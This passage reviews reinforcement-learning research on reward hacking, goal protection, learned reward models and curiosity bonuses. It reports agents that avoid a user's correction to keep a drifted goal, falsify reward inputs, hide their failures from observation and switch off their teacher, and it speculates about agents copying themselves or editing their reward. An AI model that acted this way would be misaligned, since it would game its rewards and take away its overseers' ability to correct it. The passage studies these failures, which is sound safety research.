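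This protection has two gaps. First, if the utility function reads a reward signal, the realistic chess agent may still have an incentive to alter the chess program so that it reports wins, because this changes the information the function receives without changing the function. Second, the proof covers only modifications that the agent chooses. In this framework, an agent trained by Q-learning follows a single policy even as its behaviour changes with learning. An agent could therefore foresee that further training will change its goal but be unable to prevent it, unless it can influence its experience or training.

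Protecting a goal is also harmful when the goal is wrong. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the values of rocks and diamonds by stepping on certain tiles.

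| How the agent judges a plan | What the optimal agent does |
|---|---|
| By the reward functions in force later | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present function, foreseeing that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| By its present function, as if its later actions would follow that function in any case | Accepts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |
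| By the function the user intends, which it has to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

The agent in the second row is the realistic agent from the 2016 paper. If its goal is right when the teacher leaves, its foresight helps it keep that goal. If its goal has already drifted, the same foresight gives it a reason to avoid the teacher, and restoring the original reward may then have little effect. The agent in the third row accepts correction but has no reason to guard its goal against accidents.

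These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, an agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that protects its reward function may also still falsify the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

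### Building goal protection into training

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the idea into a working algorithm in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When a new experience brings a reward very different from the agent's prediction, the algorithm trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

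The researchers tested the algorithm in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch made rocks appear to be worth +10. The protected agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the false rewards.

The protected agents needed sound values, so the researchers first trained them on data without exploits. In one gridworld, 300 steps of this training were enough in every run, but without it the algorithm did no better than an ordinary learner. The method can also fail if the agent already values the exploit. In CoastRunners, an example Opryshko and colleagues give, an agent that has learned to value the targets would have no reason to avoid circling them.

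One variant of the algorithm, which compared the policy before and after a single learning step, did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because the agent's estimates already favoured the new behaviour by the time the policy changed. Slow drift could get past a check based on present values in the same way, since the values would shift along with the behaviour. The paper's formal guarantee caps the harm from each accepted experience at twice the error of the agent's estimates, but not the total harm, so many small losses could add up. The designers added the check, so its success is not evidence that trained agents protect their goals of their own accord.

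### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents mostly will not pursue reward for its own sake. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that, when it can't have both, reliably chooses to get the reward rather than do the task.

Turner's main example is a robot that clears up rubbish while a person presses a button to reward it. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, since training has never strengthened any tendency to pursue it. A robot that aims to clear rubbish could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and clear up less, so it would have a reason to avoid pressing it,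 as in the goal-protection argument.

Textbook proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the optimal policy seem to imply that an agent would seek out reward. In value iteration, for example, the value of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would spread back, one step at a time, until the agent set off to get it. Turner replies that such proofs require far more exploration than any real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If so, the dominance lemma would be true but have little bearing on the agents that training produces.

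In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without building a model of the world to plan with. The essay suggests that its main lessons apply more widely, but Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may well have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

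In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano objected that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training will tend to select the reward-seeking policy. Turner had already answered a version of this argument in the essay. If a robot earns a reward only when it clears up rubbish, training favours robots that aim at clear floors just as much as it favours robots that aim at reward. Evolution likewise selected people for reproductive success without making them pursue it above all else.

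Turner's answer works best when the reward matches the task throughout training. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that the two often differ slightly. An AI trained on human ratings, for example, can almost always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like. Where such differences are common, a policy that predicts the ratings has a steady advantage, which seems to support Christiano's view.

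### What a planning agent pursues

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes suggested a weaker claim about model-based agents, which learn a model of the world and use it to plan. He proposed saying that such an agent will not necessarily try to maximise reward. His earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which Turner cites, describes how these agents might come to value things.

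Byrnes's agent cannot use the true reward function to evaluate an imagined plan, so it has to use a learned value function, which estimates future reward from past experience. The agent therefore pursues whatever its value function rates highly, which in unfamiliar situations can differ from what is actually rewarded. For example, some people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would produce a large reward in the brain, because they foresee addiction and judge it to be bad.

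Byrnes also explains why a learner may never come to value the reward signal itself. Learning depends on the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward predicted. Suppose a child has learned to predict a reward of exactly 1 from sweets. If the child later learns that certain brain signals accompany sweets, the prediction error is still 0, so the signals gain no value of their own. Byrnes thinks a weak drive for reward, as one desire among many, is more plausible than a drive that outweighs everything else. Even so, Byrnes advises against controlling a robot with a reward button, because the robot might or might not want to take the button.

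The same essay criticises *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* for loosely describing reinforcement-learning agents as planning to maximise future reward. The criticism doesn't affect the paper's theorems, which are about an agent defined as maximising future reward. But it is a reason not to assume that ordinary training will produce such an agent.

Turner's restriction to model-free methods may not exclude planning agents either. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that a model-free method can train a network that learns to plan with a model of the world. That network might then pursue reward, even though nobody designed it to plan.

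### Rewards that adapt to their users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. Their rewards would come from measurable signals in the world, such as heart rates, exam results or profits. To keep these rewards in line with what people want, Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network choose and combine the signals according to the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would then adjust the network, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

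Silver has argued that such a system would correct itself. In his example, an agent that began to cover the world in paperclips would change course because people's distress would change its reward. He added that much research was still needed to make this safe. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* also reports the argument that real-world constraints, such as the need for medical studies, would slow reckless progress.

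Byrnes (2025) replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable agent could exploit any such reward. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes adds that letting feedback choose among a hundred signals does not help if every combination is dangerous. He also expects the learned value function to differ from the reward in new situations. Feedback could correct it afterwards, but that would be too late if the agent had already copied itself elsewhere or edited its reward.

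Byrnes claims that every combination is dangerous, but supports this with examples rather than a proof. Byrnes also accepts that the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and fixing its reward will keep working until agents can plan around the fixes. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law offers Silver and Sutton some support, but only for limited optimisation, and Silver and Sutton's plan relies on a lot of autonomous learning for each piece of feedback.

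Silver and Sutton's sketch describes how the reward would adapt but not how the agent would plan for the changes. The table for the rocks-and-diamonds grid suggests that the way an agent plans for them affects whether it accepts correction. An agent that judges plans by its later reward has a reason to steer the feedback, and one that foresees changes to its present reward has a reason to avoid the feedback. The other two agents would accept correction.

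### Planning, exploration and foresight

Suppose Turner's robot could reach its own reward button. If it plans for the reward it will later receive, it will press the button once it understands what the button does. If it plans with a learned value function, it will press the button only if training has led it to value the result. Armstrong and colleagues assume the first kind of planning, and Byrnes assumes the second.

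For the second kind of robot, it matters when it first presses the button. If it does so by accident early in training, the reward makes it more likely to press again, and the habit may form before it cares much about rubbish. If it reaches the button only after it has learned to clear up and can foresee how pressing would change it, it may keep away. Turner therefore suggests keeping the button out of reach until then. Byrnes adds that a robot with enough foresight might deliberately avoid any situation where the reward doesn't match the task, and so never learn to prefer the reward. If the robot's goal had already drifted, the same caution could preserve the drifted goal.

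An agent is less able to use foresight to protect its goal when it generates reward from its own judgement. It can influence its grade in every episode, so it keeps exploring ways to raise it. Each slightly generous grade adds only a little reward, and the update follows automatically, so there is no single decision that the agent could foresee and refuse. The agent could still protect its goal by grading honestly every time, but it would have to value honest grading before training began to reward generous grading.

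## Experiments in which a learned reward replaces the teacher

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver experiment, the agent learns a copy of the caregiver's reward, and that copy stops changing once the caregiver leaves. The agent therefore can't raise its reward through its own grades, as an agent that grades itself can, and any later drift is in the policy alone. This makes the experiment the most direct small-scale test of what happens when a learned reward replaces a teacher.

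### The caregiver experiment

Each episode gives the agent 20 steps in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. The obstacles, the green square and the agent start in random places, and a new grid appears whenever the agent reaches the square, so memorising one route does not help. The caregiver provides the reward Rₛ for the first 6,000 episodes, after which the copy's prediction Rᵢ replaces it.

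The copy is a neural network of the same design as the policy. It learns from the stored rewards by minimising the mean squared error, the average of (Rₛ − Rᵢ)². Most actions earn nothing from the caregiver, so a useless copy that always predicted 0 could have a low error. If one action in 20 earned 0.4, its error would be only 0.16/20 = 0.008. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore balanced each training batch between rewards of different sizes. If half the actions in a batch earned 0.4, that copy's error would be 0.08.

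After the caregiver left, an agent without a learned copy of the caregiver's reward lost the behaviour, while an agent with a well-trained copy kept it. An agent whose copy was trained on a twelfth of the data fell into loops.

In the harder test, on grids with five obstacles instead of one, the agent with the copy did better than an agent that had stopped learning (p < 0.05). Its performance did not differ significantly from that of an agent that still received the caregiver's true reward (p = 0.32), but with only ten runs, this is weak evidence that the copy was as good as the caregiver. The pattern was similar on hand-designed grids, except for one with four rooms, where even the agent that had stopped learning did as well as possible.

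### How a poor copy produces loops

Each time the number of stored rewards doubled, the copy's error fell about tenfold. If that trend held over the whole range, training on a twelfth of the data would make the error nearly 4,000 times larger.

Even so, a copy can have a small average error and still reward walking in a loop. Suppose the agent circles a block of four squares, which takes four steps forward and four turns and subtracts 0.18 from its reward. If the copy wrongly predicts a reward of 0.1 for each of the eight actions, the agent earns 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62. If the copy is right about the green square, walking there in eight actions, five of them steps forward, earns 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175. The squared error on the loop is only 0.01 per action, and it hardly affects the average if the agent rarely walked in such loops while the caregiver was there. Once the copy replaces the caregiver,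 the agent learns to walk in loops often and receives no further feedback that could correct the copy.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready to leave its caregiver when the benefit of one more piece of feedback no longer justifies getting it. They add that a learner can only weakly estimate this benefit. One difficulty appeared in the looping agent, whose internal reward kept rising although its copy was poor.

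### Learning to help

In another of their tasks, the caregiver rewards the learner for helping. A fixed search program moves a second agent towards the green square, but a boulder blocks its way. The learner can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere, and the caregiver rewards it only when the second agent reaches the square. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, a learner without a learned copy of the caregiver's reward stopped helping, while one with a copy kept helping in new grids.

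Rong and Kleiman-Weiner say that rewarding the learner as soon as it has moved the boulder might be more natural, because its part is then over. But unless the learner could infer the purpose of the reward, it would come to treat moving boulders as the goal. They did not test this version.

Their own results leave a similar possibility open. In every grid, the second agent could reach the square only if the learner moved the boulder, so a learner that aimed only to clear boulders could have looked just as helpful. A grid in which the boulder doesn't initially block the second agent would help distinguish that aim from the aim of helping the agent.

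### When the teacher is wrong

A copy can also be faulty because the teacher was faulty. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studied this in a small simulated world where people become thirsty and ask for water. The learner has two steps to serve each request and can also earn a reward from a task of its own. A teacher network, the "mother", passes on a measure that scores each action from 0 to 1 according to the harm it would do to others. The learner may choose only actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, those with the highest score. The learned measure therefore restricts the policy instead of rewarding it, as the copy in the caregiver experiment does.

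Balogh gave the teacher a rule that was too cautious in one place and incomplete in another, then compared three learners. The first kept the measure it had learned from the teacher fixed, and so kept both faults. The second went on updating the measure from what happened to the people, which repaired both. The third also updated it from its own reward. It repaired the excessive caution, which had been reducing its reward, but in four of five runs it exploited the gap in the rule. Further learning can therefore correct a faulty copy of the teacher's rule if it uses evidence from outside the learner, and the learner's own reward is a poor substitute for that evidence.

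With an accurate measure, the learner still cared for others after the teacher was removed. Harm stayed at the lowest possible level in all five runs, even when the reward for the learner's own task rose from 2 to 60 and the policy kept learning in a larger world with new people. This agrees with the finding that a well-trained copy preserves the original goal, but Balogh had supplied a correct model of the world and a fixed definition of harm, and had kept the learner's own reward from changing the measure.

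Balogh also proves a result that helps explain why behaviour disappears without a copy. If nothing in a learner's objective or inputs depends on what counts as harm, reversing the harm labels does not change its learning at all. Similarly, once the caregiver has gone, the reward of the agent without a copy does not depend on reaching the green square.

The measure itself can drift if it continues to learn from a bad source. An action that causes someone's request to go unserved should score 0.2. Suppose a fraction f of each update comes from a source that rates everything as 1. The score then moves towards

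0.2(1 − f) + f

which equals 0.5 when f is 0.375. Above that fraction, the learner will eventually be free to ignore requests. With f at 0.40, the measure first permitted a wrong action after 27 updates. Across the fractions above the threshold, the learner's behaviour became noticeably worse only 129 to 535 updates after that, once the policy had discovered what it could now do. Someone watching only the behaviour would have noticed the drift late.

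In another trial, the learner could hide its failures from observation. A measure trained on the resulting reports recorded no harm, while the true harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. The internal signal diverged from the task, as it did for the agent that walked in loops.

In one version of the experiment, the learner could switch the teacher off, after which nothing interrupted the learner's own task. When that task earned a reward of 6 per step and serving a request earned 3, the learner frequently switched the teacher off in all five runs.

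### Training the reward and the policy together

While the caregiver was present, the policy learned from the true reward and the copy only recorded it, so a half-trained copy could not distort the policy's training. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied agents without this separation, which learn from a reward model that is still being trained.

In one task, an agent moves a small window over a cluttered image to find out which digit it contains. A classifier estimates the probability of the correct digit from what the window has shown so far, and the policy's reward rises with this probability. At first, the classifier's estimates are poor, so the reward depends little on whether the window was in a useful place. The policy therefore fails to find the digit, and the classifier improves slowly because it has to learn from images of clutter.

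The usual reward in such systems is log q − log p, where q is the classifier's probability for the correct answer and p is the probability before looking, which is 0.1 for ten equally common digits. The logarithm magnifies errors when probabilities are small. If a perfect classifier would give 0.1 and the real one gives 0.15 or 0.05 with equal chance, the reward is too high by 0.41 or too low by 0.69, an average error of −0.14. If the perfect classifier would give 0.8, the same errors of 0.05 in either direction produce an average error of only −0.002. The logarithmic reward is therefore least reliable early in training, when the agent has seen little and probabilities are low.

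Li and colleagues replaced it with a clipped linear reward:

r = max(q − p, 0)

Without clipping, the errors in the example would be 0.05 in either direction and average zero. Clipping removes negative rewards, on the grounds that observations should rarely make the correct answer less likely than it was at the start. But because this removes errors in only one direction, the remaining errors no longer average zero.

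The clipped linear reward led to faster learning and higher final accuracy on the digit task and on a task where a robot walks around a table to count partly hidden objects. On a third task, in which an agent learns to tell up to 128 of its own skills apart, it roughly matched a more complicated method that uses several classifiers. With a fixed, fully trained classifier, all the rewards tested on the digit task performed similarly, so the advantage seems to come from coping better with a reward model that is still learning.

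These experiments used three runs each and measured how well the agents learned, not whether their goals changed. They explain why it helped to train the copy for a while before the policy relied on it, but they don't test the loss, retention or looping found with the caregiver. A clipped linear reward would probably not have prevented the loops. Li and colleagues assume that the classifier's errors average out, but a looping policy keeps returning to places where the copy consistently overestimates the reward.

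### Wrong goals without a reward model

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, even without a reward model. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

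The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys because keys were more common than rewards and reliably led to rewards during training. In the test, detours to collect unnecessary keys delayed the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, seven such detours of five steps each would reduce the value of the last chest by about 30 per cent.

The looping agent in the caregiver experiment scored well on the reward it was learning from, but that reward was faulty. The key collector had a correct reward and scored lower on it than it could have. Unlike the looping agent, it competently pursued the wrong aim in new situations. Its training had ended before the test, so this behavior was not drift during further learning.

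A related experiment shows that an agent's estimates of future reward can be a poor guide to its aim. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The agent was trained with a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Yet the policy had learned to move right, not to reach the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

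### How much training prevents the wrong goal

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in CoinRun. Over-collecting keys was harder to correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Agents kept collecting too many keys until the mazes with 10 keys made up about 10 per cent of training. The study reproduces the result on keys, but it has no caregiver or learned reward.

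They also prove that training may not correct a wrong goal if few mazes distinguish it from the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1 per cent of training mazes distinguish the two goals. A policy that fails completely in those mazes lowers its average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can leave the wrong goal in place.

Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best return possible in a maze and the return the agent actually gets. If training keeps the largest regret in any maze below 0.01, no change in the mix of mazes can raise the average regret above 0.01. In practice, the method searches for mazes with high regret and trains the agent on them more often, which usually helped. In one task, a mouse had learned to run to a corner instead of to the cheese. When only 1 per cent of the mazes had the cheese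 elsewhere, the method worked and ordinary training failed.

In mazes with keys and chests, however, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible return from the agent's own best attempts, but in mazes with few chests the agent rarely did well by chance. The estimate was too low, so the method underestimated the agent's regret. When a program calculated the true best return, the same method prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal at every proportion of unusual mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

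All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, but it may be wrong there once a learned copy has replaced the teacher. A copy trained where keys almost always lead to chests might reward the keys themselves. Extra training in mazes full of keys would then strengthen the mistake. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a similar point in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* about agents that plan with a learned reward model. If that model is biased, giving the agent a better understanding of the world can make matters worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

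### Whether an earlier goal persists

The closest evidence on persistence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents to reach a different object. When tested with two objects at a time, the agents made fairly consistent choices. A model that gave each agent a single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing.

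After training on the second goal, the agents still valued features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the new goal's other feature gained less value than it would have without the overlap. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level by adding to the values of its features.

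For example, suppose the level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. A red ring then starts with a value of 0.5, so training on it adds 0.25 each to red and ring.

| | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
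| After training on red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

In this simplified case, the agent would still prefer its old goal. Real agents learn some features more easily than others, and shape generally affected their choices more than colour. The full model allows for this, and it predicted choices better than a version based only on the most recent goal. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

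Both rewards in these experiments came from outside the agent, and Brown and Young did not return to the first reward to see how quickly the first goal recovered. They also trained each agent only once, although the large number of combinations partly makes up for this. Their results need not conflict with the rapid loss of behaviour after the caregiver left, because the agents had different opportunities to unlearn. In the main comparisons, mazes in the second period contained only the new goal, so the agents could not learn that the old one no longer earned a reward. The agent without a copy, by contrast, kept meeting the green square, and each walk there earned no reward and left it worse off.

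## Experiments with curiosity and other built-in rewards

A curiosity bonus, unlike a learned copy of a teacher's reward, is not based on the task. Designers add it because an agent that explores widely is more likely to find a rare reward, and evolution may have favoured curious animals for a similar reason. But if the bonus never runs out, the agent may keep collecting it and neglect the task.

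### From prediction error to reward

A curious agent trains a second neural network, the predictor, alongside its policy. At each step, the predictor takes the current observation and the agent's action and predicts the next observation. The bonus is the squared error of the prediction:

bonus = (actual observation − predicted observation)²

The predictor then learns from its error. Suppose an observation is a single number, and the predictor predicts 0.2 when the true value is 0.8. The bonus is the squared error, 0.36. After some training, it predicts 0.75 in the same situation, and the bonus falls to 0.0025. Familiar places therefore come to give little bonus, and the agent has to go elsewhere to get more. When the observations are images, most systems first compress each one into a short list of features, because errors in predicting raw pixels can come from irrelevant details.

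The designer multiplies the bonus by a weight, w, and adds it to the task reward.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) tested a curiosity bonus in VizDoom, a 3D game in which the agent earned a task reward only by reaching a vest. When the vest was easy to find, curious agents learned much faster than agents that explored randomly. As a check, the researchers replaced the bonus with random noise in a harder version of the game, and none of those agents reached the vest.

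Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With learned features, the agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, agents learned to hit bricks and stay alive because each destroyed brick leaves a more complicated pattern, while losing returns the agent to an opening it has seen many times. In some games, such as Atlantis, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

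Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players through a task by giving them new experiences. If so, the bonus matched the task because of how people had designed the games, and in other environments an agent could easily earn the bonus without making progress on the task.

### The noisy-television problem

Some things stay unpredictable however much the predictor learns. Suppose a maze contains a television, and the agent can press a button that makes the screen show either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25. Meanwhile the corridors become familiar and their bonus falls towards 0. Pressing the button then brings more reward than anything else the agent has tried, so it learns to press more often.

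Even a small bonus can make the screen worth more than the goal. With w at 0.4, the screen pays 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 a step. At a discount factor of 0.99, watching for ever has a return of

0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10

A goal that gives a single reward of 1 and ends the episode is worth at most 1. Even if the agent can return to the screen afterwards, it may still do better by ignoring the goal. If the goal is ten steps away, the agent misses about 1.8 in reward from watching the screen during the round trip and gains only 0.9 from the goal.

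This result depends on the bonus lasting. If the bonus halved with each look, watching forever would be worth only about 0.2, and the best policy would be to look four times and then leave for the goal.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in a 3D maze with both a task reward for reaching the goal and a curiosity bonus. In one version, the maze contained a television whose channel the agents could change. The television drastically slowed learning, but with long enough training, agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently even though the screen was still there. So a bonus that doesn't run out doesn't necessarily distract an agent permanently.

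The features in the VizDoom experiment were meant to prevent this kind of distraction by describing only what the agent can influence. They made the bonus insensitive to changes outside the agent's control. But an agent with a remote control can influence the screen, which probably explains why such features did not solve the problem in the maze.

The problem also turns up without a planted television. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a programmer whose Pokémon-playing agent ran into a version of it because of the game's flickering bushes.

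### Removing the randomness

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave the predictor a problem with no randomness. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the predictor is trained to produce the same list. The right answer for a given image never changes, so the error falls as the image becomes familiar. A television with a few channels would soon stop attracting the agent. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out that a screen with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the agent watching forever.

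The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Without any game reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Its score rose for a while, since keys open doors to new rooms, but did not stay high because the agent had no reason to repeat actions that had become familiar. When the agent also received the game reward, the best version often found 22 rooms.

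Agents trained on both rewards often kept playing with dangerous objects after they had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get. For example, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations still bring a bonus when safer ones no longer do, because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

The way the agent counted its rewards may have contributed to this habit. Its return from the game ended when it died, but its return from curiosity continued into the next game, so an agent that had already collected the available game rewards had little to lose by dying. The researchers noticed the habit by watching the agents and did not test whether it would persist without the curiosity bonus.

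### Why a potential-based bonus is safe

A bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. Their method assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as how close the agent is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is the discounted difference

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

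If an agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its total discounted bonus is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel the same way. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

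If the episode ends after N steps, a term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Setting the potential to 0 at the end removes this term. Ng and colleagues also prove that any bonus of another form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in small circles.

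A curiosity bonus for watching television doesn't have the required form. Under that form, an agent that stays in a place with potential Φ receives a reward of γΦ − Φ, which is −0.01Φ at a discount factor of 0.99. An ordinary room that gives no reward must therefore have a potential of 0, and a screen that gives 0.1 a step must have a potential of −10. Walking from the room to the screen would then bring a penalty of 9.9, which exactly cancels the discounted reward from all later watching. A curiosity bonus has no such penalty. It also depends on everything the predictor has learned so far, whereas Ng and colleagues' potential depends only on the current situation.

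The proof doesn't guarantee that a bonus will help. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes in robotics have used simpler bonuses that lack this protection. The protection also does little once a teacher has left. If the task reward is zero, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to keep its old goal or adopt a new one.

### Taking the bonus back

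Forbes and colleagues found a way to convert most curiosity bonuses into a potential-based form. The agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the algorithm subtracts all the earlier bonuses, adjusted for discounting. For example, suppose an agent earns a bonus of 0.1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, their discounted total is 0.297. The algorithm subtracts 0.306 on the fourth step, which also discounts to 0.297, so the discounted bonuses add up to zero.

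The proof requires that later actions do not affect an earlier bonus. This holds for most curiosity methods but not for most forms of empowerment, which depend on what the agent could do next.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a weight divided by the number of visits to a position during the current episode. Because the count restarted each episode, the bonus never ran out, and it could reward delay. With a weight of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.995, an agent one step from the goal loses 0.005 by waiting a step, but earns a bonus of 0.0125 if this is its first visit to that position.

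| Bonus | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 635 | Did not learn the task |
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Taken back at the end of the episode | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Taken back ten steps later | 38.0 | 1.19 million |

In the last two rows, the algorithm also subtracted the average bonus from each bonus. Without this correction, agents whose bonus was taken back at the end failed to learn the task, even though taking it back doesn't change which policy is best. Forbes and colleagues had warned that a large deduction on the last step could temporarily teach an agent that places it reaches late in an episode are bad.

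The second test by Forbes and colleagues used a grid with a cliff, where the best route takes 13 steps. An agent without a bonus learned this route in about 500 episodes. An agent with an ordinary bonus from random network distillation needed about 4,000 episodes to reach a similar score and settled on a worse route. Nothing in the grid was random, although Forbes and colleagues call this a textbook case of the noisy-television problem. They made the predictor learn very slowly to keep the bonus from disappearing, so the test is better evidence about long-lasting bonuses than about noise. On a longer grid, all the agents' final routes differed by only about one step on average.

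### Rewarding knowledge

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They follow a Bayesian account, in which the agent starts with beliefs about its environment and updates them, and they treat the agent's entire history as part of its situation. A potential can then depend on the agent's knowledge as well as its position. In this account, information is valuable only if it helps the agent earn more task reward, so random television pictures have no value.

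A bonus provably becomes harmless if its potential never falls and has an upper limit. For example, an agent facing 100 levers could have a potential equal to the number of levers it has tried. The potential cannot rise above 100, so the bonus must run out. In general, after enough training, the best policy under the total reward is arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. The proof assumes episodes of equal length, but a designer can adjust the last bonus when an episode ends early.

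Lidayan and colleagues tried this on a small version of the television problem, with eight positions in a row and the task reward at the far end. Near the start, a "watch" action moved the agent at random between two positions, so the predictor was wrong half the time. An ordinary curiosity bonus with a large enough weight reliably produced agents that watched and earned almost no task reward. The researchers then replaced it with a bonus based partly on the predictor's best accuracy so far over a fixed set of moves. Across 20 runs, agents with the new bonus found the task reward sooner than agents without a bonus and did not get stuck watching.

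They also used Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. When the bonus was the car's distance from the bottom, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. A potential based on the current distance prevented this but didn't speed up learning, while one based on the greatest distance so far prevented it and sped up learning. The researchers had to choose each potential by hand, though, and a poorly chosen one can prevent the problem without helping the agent learn.

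*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards learning progress more directly. The bonus is the logarithm of the error expected from the predictor before its latest update, minus the logarithm of its error now. If the average squared error on a television is 0.25 before and after the update, the bonus averages about zero. The agent gets a bonus for a new corridor only while the predictor is getting better at predicting it.

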